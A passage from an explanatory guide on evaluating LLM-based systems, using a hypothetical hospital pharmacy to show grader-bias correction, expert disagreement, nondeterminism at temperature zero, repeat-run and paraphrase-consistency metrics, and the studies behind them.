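Corrections can also produce impossible values. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one catalogue fell below zero because the specificity was estimated from three labels. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracies were above 100%. The evaluator can at least see that something is wrong in these cases. More often, a small sample gives a plausible estimate with a very wide interval. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), 48 human-marked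 answers per condition gave an interval of −14.6 to +19.7 points for a corrected difference.

### Why high agreement is not enough

Researchers often compare a grader's marks with people's on a small sample, report high agreement, and then analyse the grader's marks as if experts had given them. In September 2026 Arawjo tested this practice with evalstats. He simulated biased graders comparing equally good systems, so a sound test should find a significant difference only 5% of the time.

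For ratings from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when agreement between the grader and people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". The false-positive rate fell back to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For right-or-wrong marks, higher agreement did lower the risk, but the false-positive rate could still be about 37% at a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.81.

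This counterintuitive result probably occurs because an erratic grader's random errors hide a small, consistent preference for one system, while a precise grader has so little random error that the same preference shows up as a significant difference. Unbiased graders in the simulations did not have this problem. High agreement therefore can't rule out bias, but that is no reason to prefer an erratic grader.

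Arawjo also gives an example with a fictional researcher but real marks. Six language models scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their average score agreed with trained raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66, usually called "substantial". A standard test on the models' scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019). The raters had also marked every essay, and their marks showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06. With only 30 human-marked essays per topic, the corrected test gave a p-value of 0.31. When Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random samples, it gave a false positive in 5% of them, which is the expected rate.

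The software also requires at least 15 human marks for each system or condition, and Arawjo advises at least 30. He also advises against changing the grader's instructions after looking at those marks, because the grader would then match those marks unusually well and the correction would underestimate the grader's errors.

Whether the grader saves any work depends on the squared correlation between its marks and the experts':

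effective number of expert marks = expert marks ÷ [1 − squared correlation × (1 − expert marks ÷ all answers)]

In the pharmacy's example the squared correlation is 0.49, so 200 expert marks are worth about 360. Arawjo suggests aiming for at least 0.4 and giving up on the grader below 0.2. Even at 0.4, 30 expert marks among 300 answers are worth only about 47, so a small hospital might find it simpler to mark another 17 answers by hand.

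### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose the reference answers to 10 of the pharmacy's 200 questions are wrong, perhaps because they follow a dosing guideline that has since changed. A perfect system would score 95%. System A, with a true accuracy of 86%, would score about 82% if its mistakes never matched those in the key. A system that had learned the old guideline could score above its true accuracy, because its outdated answers would match the key.

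Correcting for the grader's mistakes will not reveal these errors if the pharmacists mark against the same key. They should use current references to judge each answer and look at the key only afterwards. They should recheck the answers marked wrong under the key and also a random sample of those marked right, because rechecking only the first group can raise the score but never lower it.

### When experts disagree

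The corrections bring a grader's marks into line with the experts' marks, but that goal is clear only if the experts agree. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 29,511 cases in which two to five physicians judged whether a reply met a criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of them. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in the marks, so replacing a few harsh markers would barely reduce the disagreement.

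Some of the disagreement comes from the questions. When a conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high, but when the medical evidence was uncertain they were no higher than usual. A pharmacy can therefore reduce disagreement by stating the patient's age, kidney function and other medicines in each question, but only a little, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

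More detailed marking schemes may help more, at least in law. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) broke each case into separate issues, and two lawyers using this scheme reached an agreement of 0.87, where 1 is perfect.

Reviewers can still disagree widely when marking German law exams. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), three reviewers independently marked each of 45 case solutions out of 100. The highest and lowest marks for a solution differed by 23.9 points on average. Marks from a model grader, GPT-5.4-mini, had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' average, and a kappa of 0.60 with it on whether solutions passed. The model's marks were typically 10.8 points from the reviewers' average, so it differed from the reviewers no more than they differed from one another.

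Nagl and colleagues then tested whether the grader could replace a reviewer, by checking whether it matched the other reviewers' marks about as well as that reviewer did. It could replace three of the five reviewers on solutions written by people, but none on solutions written by language models. The five other graders they tested also did worse on the model-written solutions. Five reviewers are too few to settle the matter, but the result on model-written solutions is more relevant because those are mostly what graders are used for. Evaluators should check a grader on answers from the kind of system they are testing.

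A single correct label is the wrong target when qualified experts with the same information disagree and none has made a mistake the others could point out. For example, they may disagree about whether to stop a drug because of a moderate interaction. A majority vote gives each answer one label but hides how close the vote was.

Suppose three pharmacists each mark system A's 200 answers. All three accept 156 answers, all three reject 16, and they split on 28. If two of the three accept 16 of those 28, the majority vote gives 172 correct answers, the same 86% as before. But all three pharmacists accepted only 78% of the answers, and at least one accepted 92%. The range from 78% to 92% is wider than the 95% confidence interval around the 86%, and adding questions wouldn't narrow it.

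The pharmacy should report all three percentages and list the 28 disputed answers separately. If it also uses a model grader, it can follow *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), which compared its graders with each of five experts and also reported the agreement among the experts. A kappa of 0.60 between the grader and a pharmacist is poor if the pharmacists agree with one another at 0.90, but about as good as anyone could expect if they agree at 0.60.

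## Asking the same question again

So far the pharmacy has asked system A each of its 200 questions once. Suppose it asks them all four more times, for five runs in total. System A answers 150 questions correctly in every run and 12 incorrectly in every run. It gets the other 38 right in some runs and wrong in others. In total, 860 of the 1,000 answers are correct, so mean accuracy is still 86%, but strict accuracy over the five runs is only 75%.

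Much of this variation is deliberate, because most products sample their tokens. The chief pharmacist might therefore ask the vendor to turn sampling off. That usually makes the answers more consistent, but it doesn't guarantee identical answers.

### Why identical input can give different output

In theory, greedy decoding (temperature zero) always produces the same answer to the same question, but in practice the answers can vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, gave 80 different answers when asked to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The most common answer appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

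Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and they round after each addition. The total can therefore depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a model does so many additions for each token that small differences can reach the raw scores.

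Rounding would give the same small error every time if the numbers were always added in the same order. The order changes because a provider's server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up the work in whatever way is fastest for the current batch size. With a large batch, each processor core can add up the numbers for one request from start to finish. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a single request's sum among several cores and combine the partial totals. The pharmacist's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, although no information passes between their requests.

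For ordinary language model serving, Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that answers vary because parallel hardware cores finish in an unpredictable order. It repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time. But when it multiplied a single row on its own and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, the results for that row differed.

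Most of these rounding differences have no effect, because the most likely token is usually much more probable than the next one. They matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. Once one token changes, the model generates the rest of the answer from different text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the problem is especially pronounced in models that reason before they answer, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning and affect accuracy.

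Oswald, Pérignon and colleagues, in a working paper on research data that language models generate, list rounding as one of several causes, along with deliberate sampling, unannounced model updates and expert routing, in which a model sends each token to a few of its many specialised sub-networks. Answers can also vary with the company that hosts the model. Higton, Tucker and Barrie had eight models classify sentences from British party manifestos, 100 times per sentence, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different hosting companies. They conclude that choosing a downloadable model and setting the temperature to zero, the usual advice to researchers, is not enough with such a service.

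### How often services fail to repeat themselves

Rover, Siqueira and colleagues (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Answer*, ran 4,104 experiments on eight models and five commercial providers, asking the models to summarise the abstracts of 30 well-known machine learning papers or extract facts from them. They set the temperature to zero and, where the provider allowed it, fixed the seed that determines the pseudo-random numbers used in sampling. The commercial services reproduced their own text only 22.1% of the time, while models on the team's own computers did so 95.6% of the time.

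Individual models differed widely from these averages. DeepSeek Chat had an exact-match rate of 80% when it extracted facts, while Perplexity Sonar, which searches the web before it answers, had a rate between 1% and 10%. According to Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, the 22% average covers only the two models that the team tested on every task. The local models were also small. To make a fairer comparison, Rover and colleagues also ran one of them, Llama 3 8B, through a cloud provider. They attributed the gap to the complexity of commercial serving systems rather than to the cloud itself.

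The differing texts mostly meant the same thing, with an average similarity in meaning above 0.97. An exact-match rate of 22% therefore overstates the problem for a user who needs only the conclusion. But a similarity score can understate it, because two long answers would score as almost identical if the only difference was a dose of 10 mg in one and 100 mg in the other.

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on 500 questions drawn from real court cases. Each question included the facts and both parties' arguments, and the model had to decide who should win. Even at temperature zero, all three models sometimes changed which party they favoured when given exactly the same question again. These were hard cases with a respectable argument on each side, and the models are now old, so the study is better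 evidence that verdicts can reverse than of how often they do in routine legal work today.

### Measuring the variation

Pairwise disagreement is the chance that two runs of the same question give different answers. To estimate it, the evaluator compares every pair of runs, so five runs make ten pairs. If system A was right four times and wrong once, four of the ten pairs disagree. If it was right three times and wrong twice, six do.

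Suppose 18 of the pharmacy's 38 mixed questions split four to one and the other 20 split three to two. The average disagreement over all 200 questions is then (18 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.6) ÷ 200, or 9.6%. If two pharmacists ask system A the same question, there is about a one in ten chance that one gets a right answer and the other a wrong one.

An evaluator could also report that the result changed on 38 of the 200 questions, or 19%. That figure is easy to understand, but it can only go up as the evaluator adds runs, so unlike pairwise disagreement, it is comparable only between tests with the same number of runs.

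Two other measures look similar in print but answer opposite questions. The all-runs-correct rate, written pass^k, is strict accuracy over k runs. The at-least-one-correct rate, written pass@k, is the chance that one or more of the k runs is correct. If p is a system's chance of answering a particular question correctly in one run, then:

pass^k = average of pᵏ over all questions

pass@k = 1 − average of (1 − p)ᵏ over all questions

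The evaluator doesn't know p, but can count groups of runs instead. When four of five runs are correct, both answers are correct in six of the ten possible pairs, so that question contributes 0.6 to pass^2. The table uses an assumed split of the 38 mixed questions: system A was right in four runs on 14 questions, three runs on 10, two runs on 10 and one run on 4.

| Number of runs, k | All correct (pass^k) | At least one correct (pass@k) |
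|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 81.2% | 90.8% |
| 3 | 78.3% | 92.7% |
| 5 | 75.0% | 94.0% |

The at-least-one-correct rate is useful when answers are easy to check. A programmer can generate five versions of a program, run automatic tests on each and keep one that passes. A pharmacist with five conflicting answers has no such test, so system A's 94% on this measure would be almost no use to her, even though a vendor could accurately advertise it.

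The all-runs-correct rate is closer to what she needs, but it means little unless the evaluator states k, the number of runs. A system with a 99% chance of answering each question correctly on each run has a pass^5 of 95% but a pass^100 of only 37%. Models are still not perfectly consistent, even on easy questions. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the best model scored 92.4% on Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time.

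Wilson's formula gives strict accuracy an error bar too. For 150 questions out of 200, the interval runs from about 69% to 80%.

### How to run a repeat test

The evaluator wants to be sure that any difference between answers came from the system and not from the test. That takes some care:

1. Save the complete request, including the vendor's instructions and any documents that go with the question, and send exactly the same bytes each time. Today's date in the instructions is enough to make it a different request.
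2. Send each question several times on the same day. Five identical answers to one question are weak evidence, because a system that gives a different answer in 45% of runs would still produce them about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). The useful information comes from averaging over many questions.
3. Repeat the whole exercise on at least one other day.
4. Test every route by which staff will reach the model, such as the vendor's app, the developer's own service or a cloud platform.
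5. Record the model version, the route, the time and every setting, including settings that the service rejected or ignored.
6. Compare the verdict, the evidence and the wording separately, and count a response that fails or breaks off as a difference.

Record-keeping takes very little storage or time. Rover and colleagues stored the prompt, model version, settings, output, software environment and timing of each run, along with digital fingerprints that reveal any later changes. This took about four kilobytes and 25 milliseconds per run.

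A change in verdict could harm a patient directly. A change in evidence matters because the pharmacist may rely on the cited guideline in deciding whether to accept the answer. A change in wording is often harmless, but anyone auditing the records later will need to know that a second request may not return the text on file.

### Suzuki's test of 14 commercial services

In October 2026, Suzuki applied a protocol much like this one to checking whether a medical device's documents meet regulatory requirements. He built 70 prompts from documents about blood glucose meters that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had published. Each prompt contained one requirement from FDA guidance and between 12,000 and 500,000 characters of documents. The model had to reply with a label (Satisfied, Not satisfied or Cannot determine), a short reason and passages copied from the documents.

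Suzuki sent the prompts to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two routes, such as Anthropic's own service and Amazon's cloud platform, Bedrock. He calls each combination of model and route a deployment. Each of the 14 deployments received every prompt five times a day for two consecutive days. He requested temperature zero and a fixed seed wherever the service accepted those settings.

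One requirement was that a study include at least two meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" and quoted a study with ten meters. In the next run, it answered "Not satisfied" and quoted a different study in the same document, with five meters and two measurements on each. The other three runs that day gave "Cannot determine".

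Each of the 14 deployments varied its response to at least one prompt, and 12 changed a label at least once over the two days. The table shows the first day's results for six of them.

| Model and route | Prompts with a changed label, out of 70 | Prompts with changed passages | Prompts with any change in the text | Chance that two runs differ in label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0% |
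| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 | 3.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 | 8.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure OpenAI | 18 | 25 | 70 | 13.7% |

The cited passages changed at least as often as the label in all 14 deployments, and more often in 12 of them. Often the passages changed while the label stayed the same. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5, through Anthropic's service, gave the same label in all five runs on 57 prompts but cited different passages on 30 of those. An evaluation that compared only the labels would have counted all 57 prompts as stable.

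Suzuki also tried two possible remedies. Reducing the models' reasoning increased the number of prompts on which labels changed in seven of the eight deployments that allowed it. For GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's own service, that number rose from 14 to 42. Shortening the prompts, by replacing whole documents with six relevant passages, helped somewhat. The chance that two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's service gave different labels fell from 8.1% to 3.3%. But in nine of the 14 deployments, the text still varied on nearly every prompt.

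The study can't separate the variation caused by sampling from the variation caused by how providers run their servers. Eight deployments rejected temperature zero and sampled at their default settings, and the four Google deployments accept temperature zero but ignore it. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature zero without reasoning. This hardly matters for a hospital, because its staff would see the combined variation.

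More seriously, Suzuki didn't measure accuracy. The table doesn't show which labels were right, so a deployment whose answers never changed could have been wrong on all 70 prompts. As with the pharmacy's 70 dangerous interactions, finding no changes in 70 prompts also still allows a true rate of change of up to 4.2%.

Suzuki discloses a commercial interest in the subject. He works for GFLOPS, a company that sells a deterministic system for this kind of assessment, and he is the named inventor on a provisional patent application for it. Evidence that rivals are unreliable would help the company's sales. Still, others can easily repeat the test of the commercial services, because it cost $1,291 and Suzuki plans to release every prompt and response.

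### Differences between days and routes

On each day, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs of every prompt, so a test on a single day would have found no variation. Between the first day and the second, however, one label changed through one Google route and two changed through the other. If chance alone decided between two labels, five runs of one followed by five of the other would happen at most about once in 500 attempts. Something in the service probably changed overnight, although the model's name stayed the same.

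For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. It examined the repeated answers to 22 of the questions, on subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many of the answers were accurate throughout, but the models sometimes presented outdated information as current. In a handful of cases they were clearly inconsistent, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

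Daily tests like these can catch problems that a two-day test would miss, but the causes of those problems are harder to identify. A new answer on Monday may come from a model update, different search results, a real change in the rules, or ordinary run-to-run variation. An evaluator can rule out run-to-run variation only by asking several times each day. The pharmacy could repeat a small set of questions every week to notice, with little effort, that the vendor has changed something.

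The service used to reach a model can matter as much as the date. Suzuki found that Claude Haiku 4.5, with the same version and settings, changed its cited passages on 11 prompts through Anthropic's service and on one through Amazon's, a gap too large to attribute to chance. He found no clear difference in labels or passages between services for the other six models. In an earlier test, published in August 2026, Full Fact reached the Gemini models through a service for developers. Google objected that this didn't represent how most people use them and that its own website had consistently debunked the same false claims. Whether or not Google is right, a hospital can avoid the question by testing the product its staff will use.

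### Majority voting

The simplest remedy is to ask each question several times and keep the most common answer. For a yes-or-no question, the effect of a five-run vote depends on how often the system is right in a single run:

| Right in one run | Right by majority of five | Two single runs disagree | Two votes disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 18% | 2% |
| 60% | 68% | 48% | 43% |
| 30% | 16% | 42% | 27% |

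Voting works very well when the system makes only occasional errors. It helps little when the system's answers are almost evenly split, and it lowers accuracy when the wrong answer is the more common one. On the pharmacy's questions, a five-run vote would give the right answer to the 150 that system A always gets right and to 24 of the 38 mixed ones. That is 174 out of 200, or 87%, a gain of one percentage point for five times as many runs.

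Voting also needs answers that software can count. Software can easily count yes-or-no answers, but it can't count five-paragraph answers about a drug interaction unless another program first extracts a verdict from each. ProFees, the system described in *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (Nassar, Lin and colleagues, 2025), avoids this difficulty because it assigns standard billing codes to doctors' visits. It runs a model three times in parallel and takes a vote on each of three ratings that determine the code. The parallel runs keep the wait short but still triple the cost.

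Accuracy varied by ±0.58 points for the full ProFees system and by ±2.19 for the strongest single-prompt version. The difference can't be attributed to voting alone, because ProFees also uses worked examples and a step in which the model criticises its own ratings. A second vote on a close case can produce a different result, so Nassar and colleagues overstate when they write that voting and fixed rules ensure repeatable results.

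When no rating wins a majority, ProFees picks the first of the tied ratings in a sorted list. That may be acceptable for a bill, which someone can correct later. For a question about a dangerous drug interaction, a hospital would do better to send a tie to a pharmacist.

### Deterministic serving

The other remedy is to remove the source of the variation with batch-invariant software, which adds up the numbers for each request in the same order no matter how many other requests the server is handling. When Thinking Machines Lab used it for the question about Feynman, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's developers then added the method to their program for running language models on one's own servers.

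Suzuki tested the method's effect on verdicts. He ran Gemma 4 31B, a downloadable model from Google, on his own server and sent it the 70 prompts five times each from eight senders at once. With batch invariance on, all 350 responses were byte-for-byte identical to those he got by sending the prompts one at a time. With it off, the text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label on five. A second model, Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern. Because Suzuki changed only one setting, this is much stronger evidence about the cause than any comparison between commercial services.

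The method slows the server. The work took 18% longer in Suzuki's test, and Thinking Machines Lab's early version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. Suzuki also found that the method doesn't work with some models, such as the newer Qwen3.8-27B.

It also covers only the model, and a product that looks up documents has other steps that can vary. Suzuki's system reads scanned pages, splits documents into passages, finds the most relevant ones and asks the model. He ran it on 337 documents and 776 combinations of device and requirement. Every step gave identical output when he interrupted it, reordered the documents or moved to another machine with the same type of graphics processor. When he turned off batch invariance for the scanning step alone, the extracted text changed for 13 of 42 scanned documents.

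On a different type of processor, 34 of the 776 labels changed. One scheduling setting on the server also changed a few labels when the system handled several requests at once. A hospital that wants reproducible answers must record the hardware and server settings as well as the model's name. No one outside Suzuki's company has yet reproduced these results.

The main benefit of such a system is that it isolates the effect of a change. If the pharmacy updates a guideline and reruns its 200 questions, every difference in the answers comes from the new guideline. With an ordinary service, it would need repeated runs to separate the effect of the update from random variation. Audits are also easier because an inspector can regenerate an old answer and check it against the record. But none of Suzuki's 14 commercial deployments offered this, so for now a hospital that wants it would probably have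 to run a downloadable model itself. The hospital would have to weigh these benefits against the accuracy it might lose by not using the strongest commercial models.

### Repeatable and wrong

Turning off sampling does not correct a model's mistakes. If a model learned an outdated maximum dose from thousands of old documents, the old figure may be its most likely answer in every run. Repeating the question would then make a pharmacist more confident in the wrong dose.

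Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models questions from MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, ten times each. They called a model consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine times. At a low temperature, Llama 3.3 70B was consistent on 98% of the questions and consistently wrong on 18% of all questions. Mixtral 8x7B was consistent on 99% and consistently wrong on 29%. These models are old. Stronger ones make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes can be just as consistent.

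Lower temperatures also made consistency less informative. At a temperature of 0.3, a smaller model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, was consistent on 79% of questions and right on 73% of those. At a temperature of 1, it was consistent on 50% and right on 86% of those. The extra randomness revealed uncertainty in answers that had been consistent at the lower temperature.

Suppose system A's vendor makes it fully deterministic, so that each of the 38 mixed questions always gets the answer it got in one typical run. About 22 of those answers are right and 16 are wrong. Strict accuracy rises from 75% to 86%, but a typical run still has 28 wrong answers out of 200. Before the change, a pharmacist who asked one of those 16 questions twice might have noticed a contradiction. Now she would get the same wrong answer both times, as she already did on the 12 questions the system always got wrong.

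## Asking the question in different words

Even a fully deterministic system guarantees the same answer only when it receives exactly the same text, and the pharmacy's staff will word the same question differently. One pharmacist asks "Can a patient on warfarin take clarithromycin?" Another types "warfarin + clari ok?" A third gives the patient's age and chest infection before naming the two drugs, a blood thinner and an antibiotic. The pharmacy's test used only one wording of each question, so it can't show whether all three pharmacists would get the same answer.

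To find out, the pharmacy needs a paraphrase set for each question, meaning several ways of asking it. These are easy to write, but it is much harder to make sure they all have the same right answer.

### How an innocent rewording can change the right answer

Suppose one test question is "Can a patient on warfarin take paracetamol for a headache?" The reference answer is yes, because an occasional normal dose has little effect on warfarin. A colleague rewords the question as "Is paracetamol all right for headaches if someone takes warfarin?"

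Changing "a headache" to "headaches" suggests that the patient may take paracetamol often. Regular use over several days can strengthen warfarin's effect and raise the risk of bleeding, so a good answer to the new version has to mention checking the patient's blood clotting. A system that adds this warning only to the second version is right both times, but a grader using the original reference answer might mark the second answer wrong. A system that omits the warning both times would appear perfectly stable, even though its second answer is incomplete.

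Replacing "paracetamol" with "a painkiller" is worse, because painkillers include ibuprofen, which is risky to take with warfarin. Brand names can cause a similar problem when one brand covers products with different ingredients.

The pharmacy should keep pairs like these as a small extra test, with a separate reference answer for each version. A paraphrase set tests only whether the system's answers stay the same when a change in wording doesn't matter, and staff also need the answers to change when it does.

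### Building a paraphrase set

The pharmacy's own log is the best guide to how people reword questions. It will contain abbreviations, brand names, spelling mistakes, fragments without a verb, and sentences by people writing in their second language. Published sets of reworded questions are usually tidier. *Same Question, Different Answers* reordered clauses, replaced words with synonyms, and changed the tone to formal, casual or polite. The paper therefore describes its results as a lower bound on the instability real users would see. It also raises a fairness concern, since people who speak a different dialect or less fluent English may get worse answers to the same question.

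Leaving out a detail differs from rewording a question because it can change the right answer. If a pharmacist forgets to give the patient's kidney function, for example, the best response may be to ask for it.

A language model can write the paraphrases cheaply. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o mini write five versions of each question at once. *Same Question, Different Answers* gave GPT-4.1-mini one randomly chosen instruction per paraphrase, which encourages more variety. It then discarded any paraphrase if the words it shared with the original made up 80% or more of the shorter text.

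Two automatic checks were then run on each paraphrase. GPT-4.1-mini checked whether it was interchangeable with the original, and a separate program estimated whether each sentence followed from the other. Checking both directions matters because a paraphrase that drops a condition may still follow from the original, even though the original no longer follows from it.

The "headaches" version might well pass both checks, since spotting the problem requires some knowledge of pharmacology, so experts also have to review the wordings. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, five people judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4% to 98.0% of them, depending on the benchmark.

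Small error rates add up over a set of paraphrases. Agreement was lowest, at 92.4%, for GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with about eight paraphrases per question. If every disagreement were a faulty paraphrase that the checks had missed, and these were spread at random, about 47% of the sets would contain at least one (1 − 0.924⁸). A faulty paraphrase doesn't always change the answer, but a single wrong answer is enough to stop a question from counting as correct under every wording.

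With three new wordings for each of 200 questions, the pharmacy has 600 to check. At a minute each, that takes a pharmacist ten hours, which is reasonable for a test that will guide a purchase. If she checks only a random 100 and finds no faults, up to 3% of all the wordings could still be faulty, enough to affect almost 9% of the questions. She should read each new wording without seeing the original and note the answer she would give, so that a hidden change of meaning shows up as a different answer. Checking only the wordings on which the system's answer changed would be quicker, but discarding faulty wordings from that group alone could only make the system look more stable.

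### Scoring the answers

Suppose system A answers all 200 questions once in each of four wordings, the original and three new ones. It gets 140 questions right under all four, 24 under three, 18 under two, 8 under one and 10 under none. That makes 676 correct answers out of 800.

| Measure | What it counts | System A |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original wording | Questions right as first written | 172 of 200, or 86% |
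| Average accuracy | Right answers over all wordings | 676 of 800, or 84.5% |
| Strict accuracy over four wordings | Questions right under every wording | 140 of 200, or 70% |
| Flip rate | Questions right under some wordings and wrong under others | 50 of 200, or 25% |

Rewording hardly changes the average because it corrects some answers and makes others wrong. Of the 172 questions that system A answered correctly as first written, it got 32 wrong under at least one new wording. Of the 28 that it first got wrong, it got 18 right under at least one new wording. A pharmacist whose wording leads to a wrong answer is not helped when a colleague's wording leads to the right one.

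Published flip rates are hard to compare because studies divide by different totals. Counting only the questions the model initially answered correctly gives 32 out of 172, or 19%, rather than the 25% in the table. A report also has to state the number of wordings, just as it has to state the number of repeated runs.

With 200 questions, Wilson's formula puts the strict accuracy between about 63% and 76%.

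### What two large studies found

*Same Question, Different Answers*, from July 2026, applied this approach to 13 models and four benchmarks, two of factual questions and two of mathematics. Averaging over the wordings changed a model's accuracy by at most 7.3 points and usually by less than five. To look beneath the average, the team labelled every answer and compared the label for the original wording with the most common label over all wordings. These differed on as many as 23% of questions. In up to 47% of paraphrase sets, the answers had at least two different labels. The results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study, were milder:

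| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Original label differs from the most common one | Sets with conflicting labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 14% | 30% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 9% | 21% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 3% | 15% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 5% | 8% |

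The 23% and 47% figures come from versions of Qwen 3 with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, which are tiny compared with commercial models. Within that family, larger models and models that reasoned before answering were more consistent. All 13 models date from spring 2025 or earlier.

Labels can conflict even when none of the answers is right, because the factual benchmarks have a third label for questions the model did not attempt. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 got only about 1% of SimpleQA right under any wording, yet its labels conflicted in 47% of the sets. Most of those conflicts must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

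Faulty paraphrases probably explain some of the instability of the better models. The team repeated the GSM8K analysis with only those paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted as equivalent. The share of questions on which the original label differed from the most common one fell by a third to a half for two strong models, from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. For the much weaker GPT-3.5 it stayed at about 13%. The paper's conclusion that its findings don't depend on how strict the filter is therefore holds for the weak models but not for these two strong ones.

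Lunardi and colleagues tested 34 models on almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. A model typically chose the same option under all six wordings on 70% to 85% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

Scores tended to fall when the wording changed. The team built 1,000 versions of each test by picking one wording per question at random, then compared each model's original score with the middle half of its scores on these versions. On MMLU, the large multiple-choice test, 28 models had original scores above this range, one had a score below it and five had scores within it. The range is very narrow on a test with thousands of questions, so an original score can fall outside it even when the difference is too small to matter. But if wording made no difference, about as many models should have gained from the change as lost.

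Lunardi and colleagues suggest that scores may have fallen on the reworded questions because the models had seen the originals in training. They noticed somewhat larger effects on older benchmarks, but with only six benchmarks the trend wasn't statistically significant. Paraphrases that changed a question's meaning would also lower the scores, and the team had not yet checked theirs by hand.

The ranking of the models hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. One wording is therefore enough to tell which of two clearly different models is better, but a buyer should expect staff to get right answers slightly less often than the published score suggests.

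Stability alone would have been a bad guide to quality in this study. Accuracy and consistency were positively correlated (0.79) among models with more than 15 billion parameters, but negatively correlated (−0.51) among smaller ones. Six models had almost identical scores of about 24% on average. A model that chose the same option number every time would get that score, and its answer would never change with the wording of the question.

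### Separating wording from chance

Strict accuracy falls as wordings are added, even if wording has no effect. If a system has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly each time, however the question is worded, it will be right under all four of four wordings on only 66% of questions (0.9⁴). On another 34%, it will be right under some wordings and wrong under others. An evaluator who asked each wording once would mistake this run-to-run variation for an effect of wording.

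The evaluator therefore needs a control, made by asking each question in its original wording as many times as there are wordings in the set. The pharmacy already has these results from its repeat test. In the first four runs, system A answered 152 of the 200 questions correctly all four times.

| What changed between the four answers | Right all four times |
|---|---|
| Nothing, same wording each time | 152 of 200, or 76% |
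| The wording | 140 of 200, or 70% |

The figure fell from 86% with one answer to 70% with answers to four different wordings. Repeating the question word for word accounts for 10 of those 16 points, so only about 6 points can be attributed to the changes in wording.

The 6-point difference should have its own error bar. Suppose that 20 questions were right in all four repeats but not under all four wordings, and 8 were the other way round. The formula for paired comparisons gives a standard error of 2.6 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 11 points. So the wording probably matters, but the pharmacy can't tell whether the effect is small or large.

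Pairwise disagreement makes fuller use of the data. It was 9.6% in the repeat test, where the wording stayed the same. Comparing every pair of the four differently worded answers, six pairs per question, gives:

(24 × 3/6 + 18 × 4/6 + 8 × 3/6) ÷ 200 = 14%

So about two thirds of the disagreement between pharmacists who use different words would occur even if they used the same words. The remaining 4.4 points have an exact meaning. If p is the chance of a right answer under one wording and q the chance under another, then:

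disagreement between wordings − disagreement within a wording = average of (p − q)²

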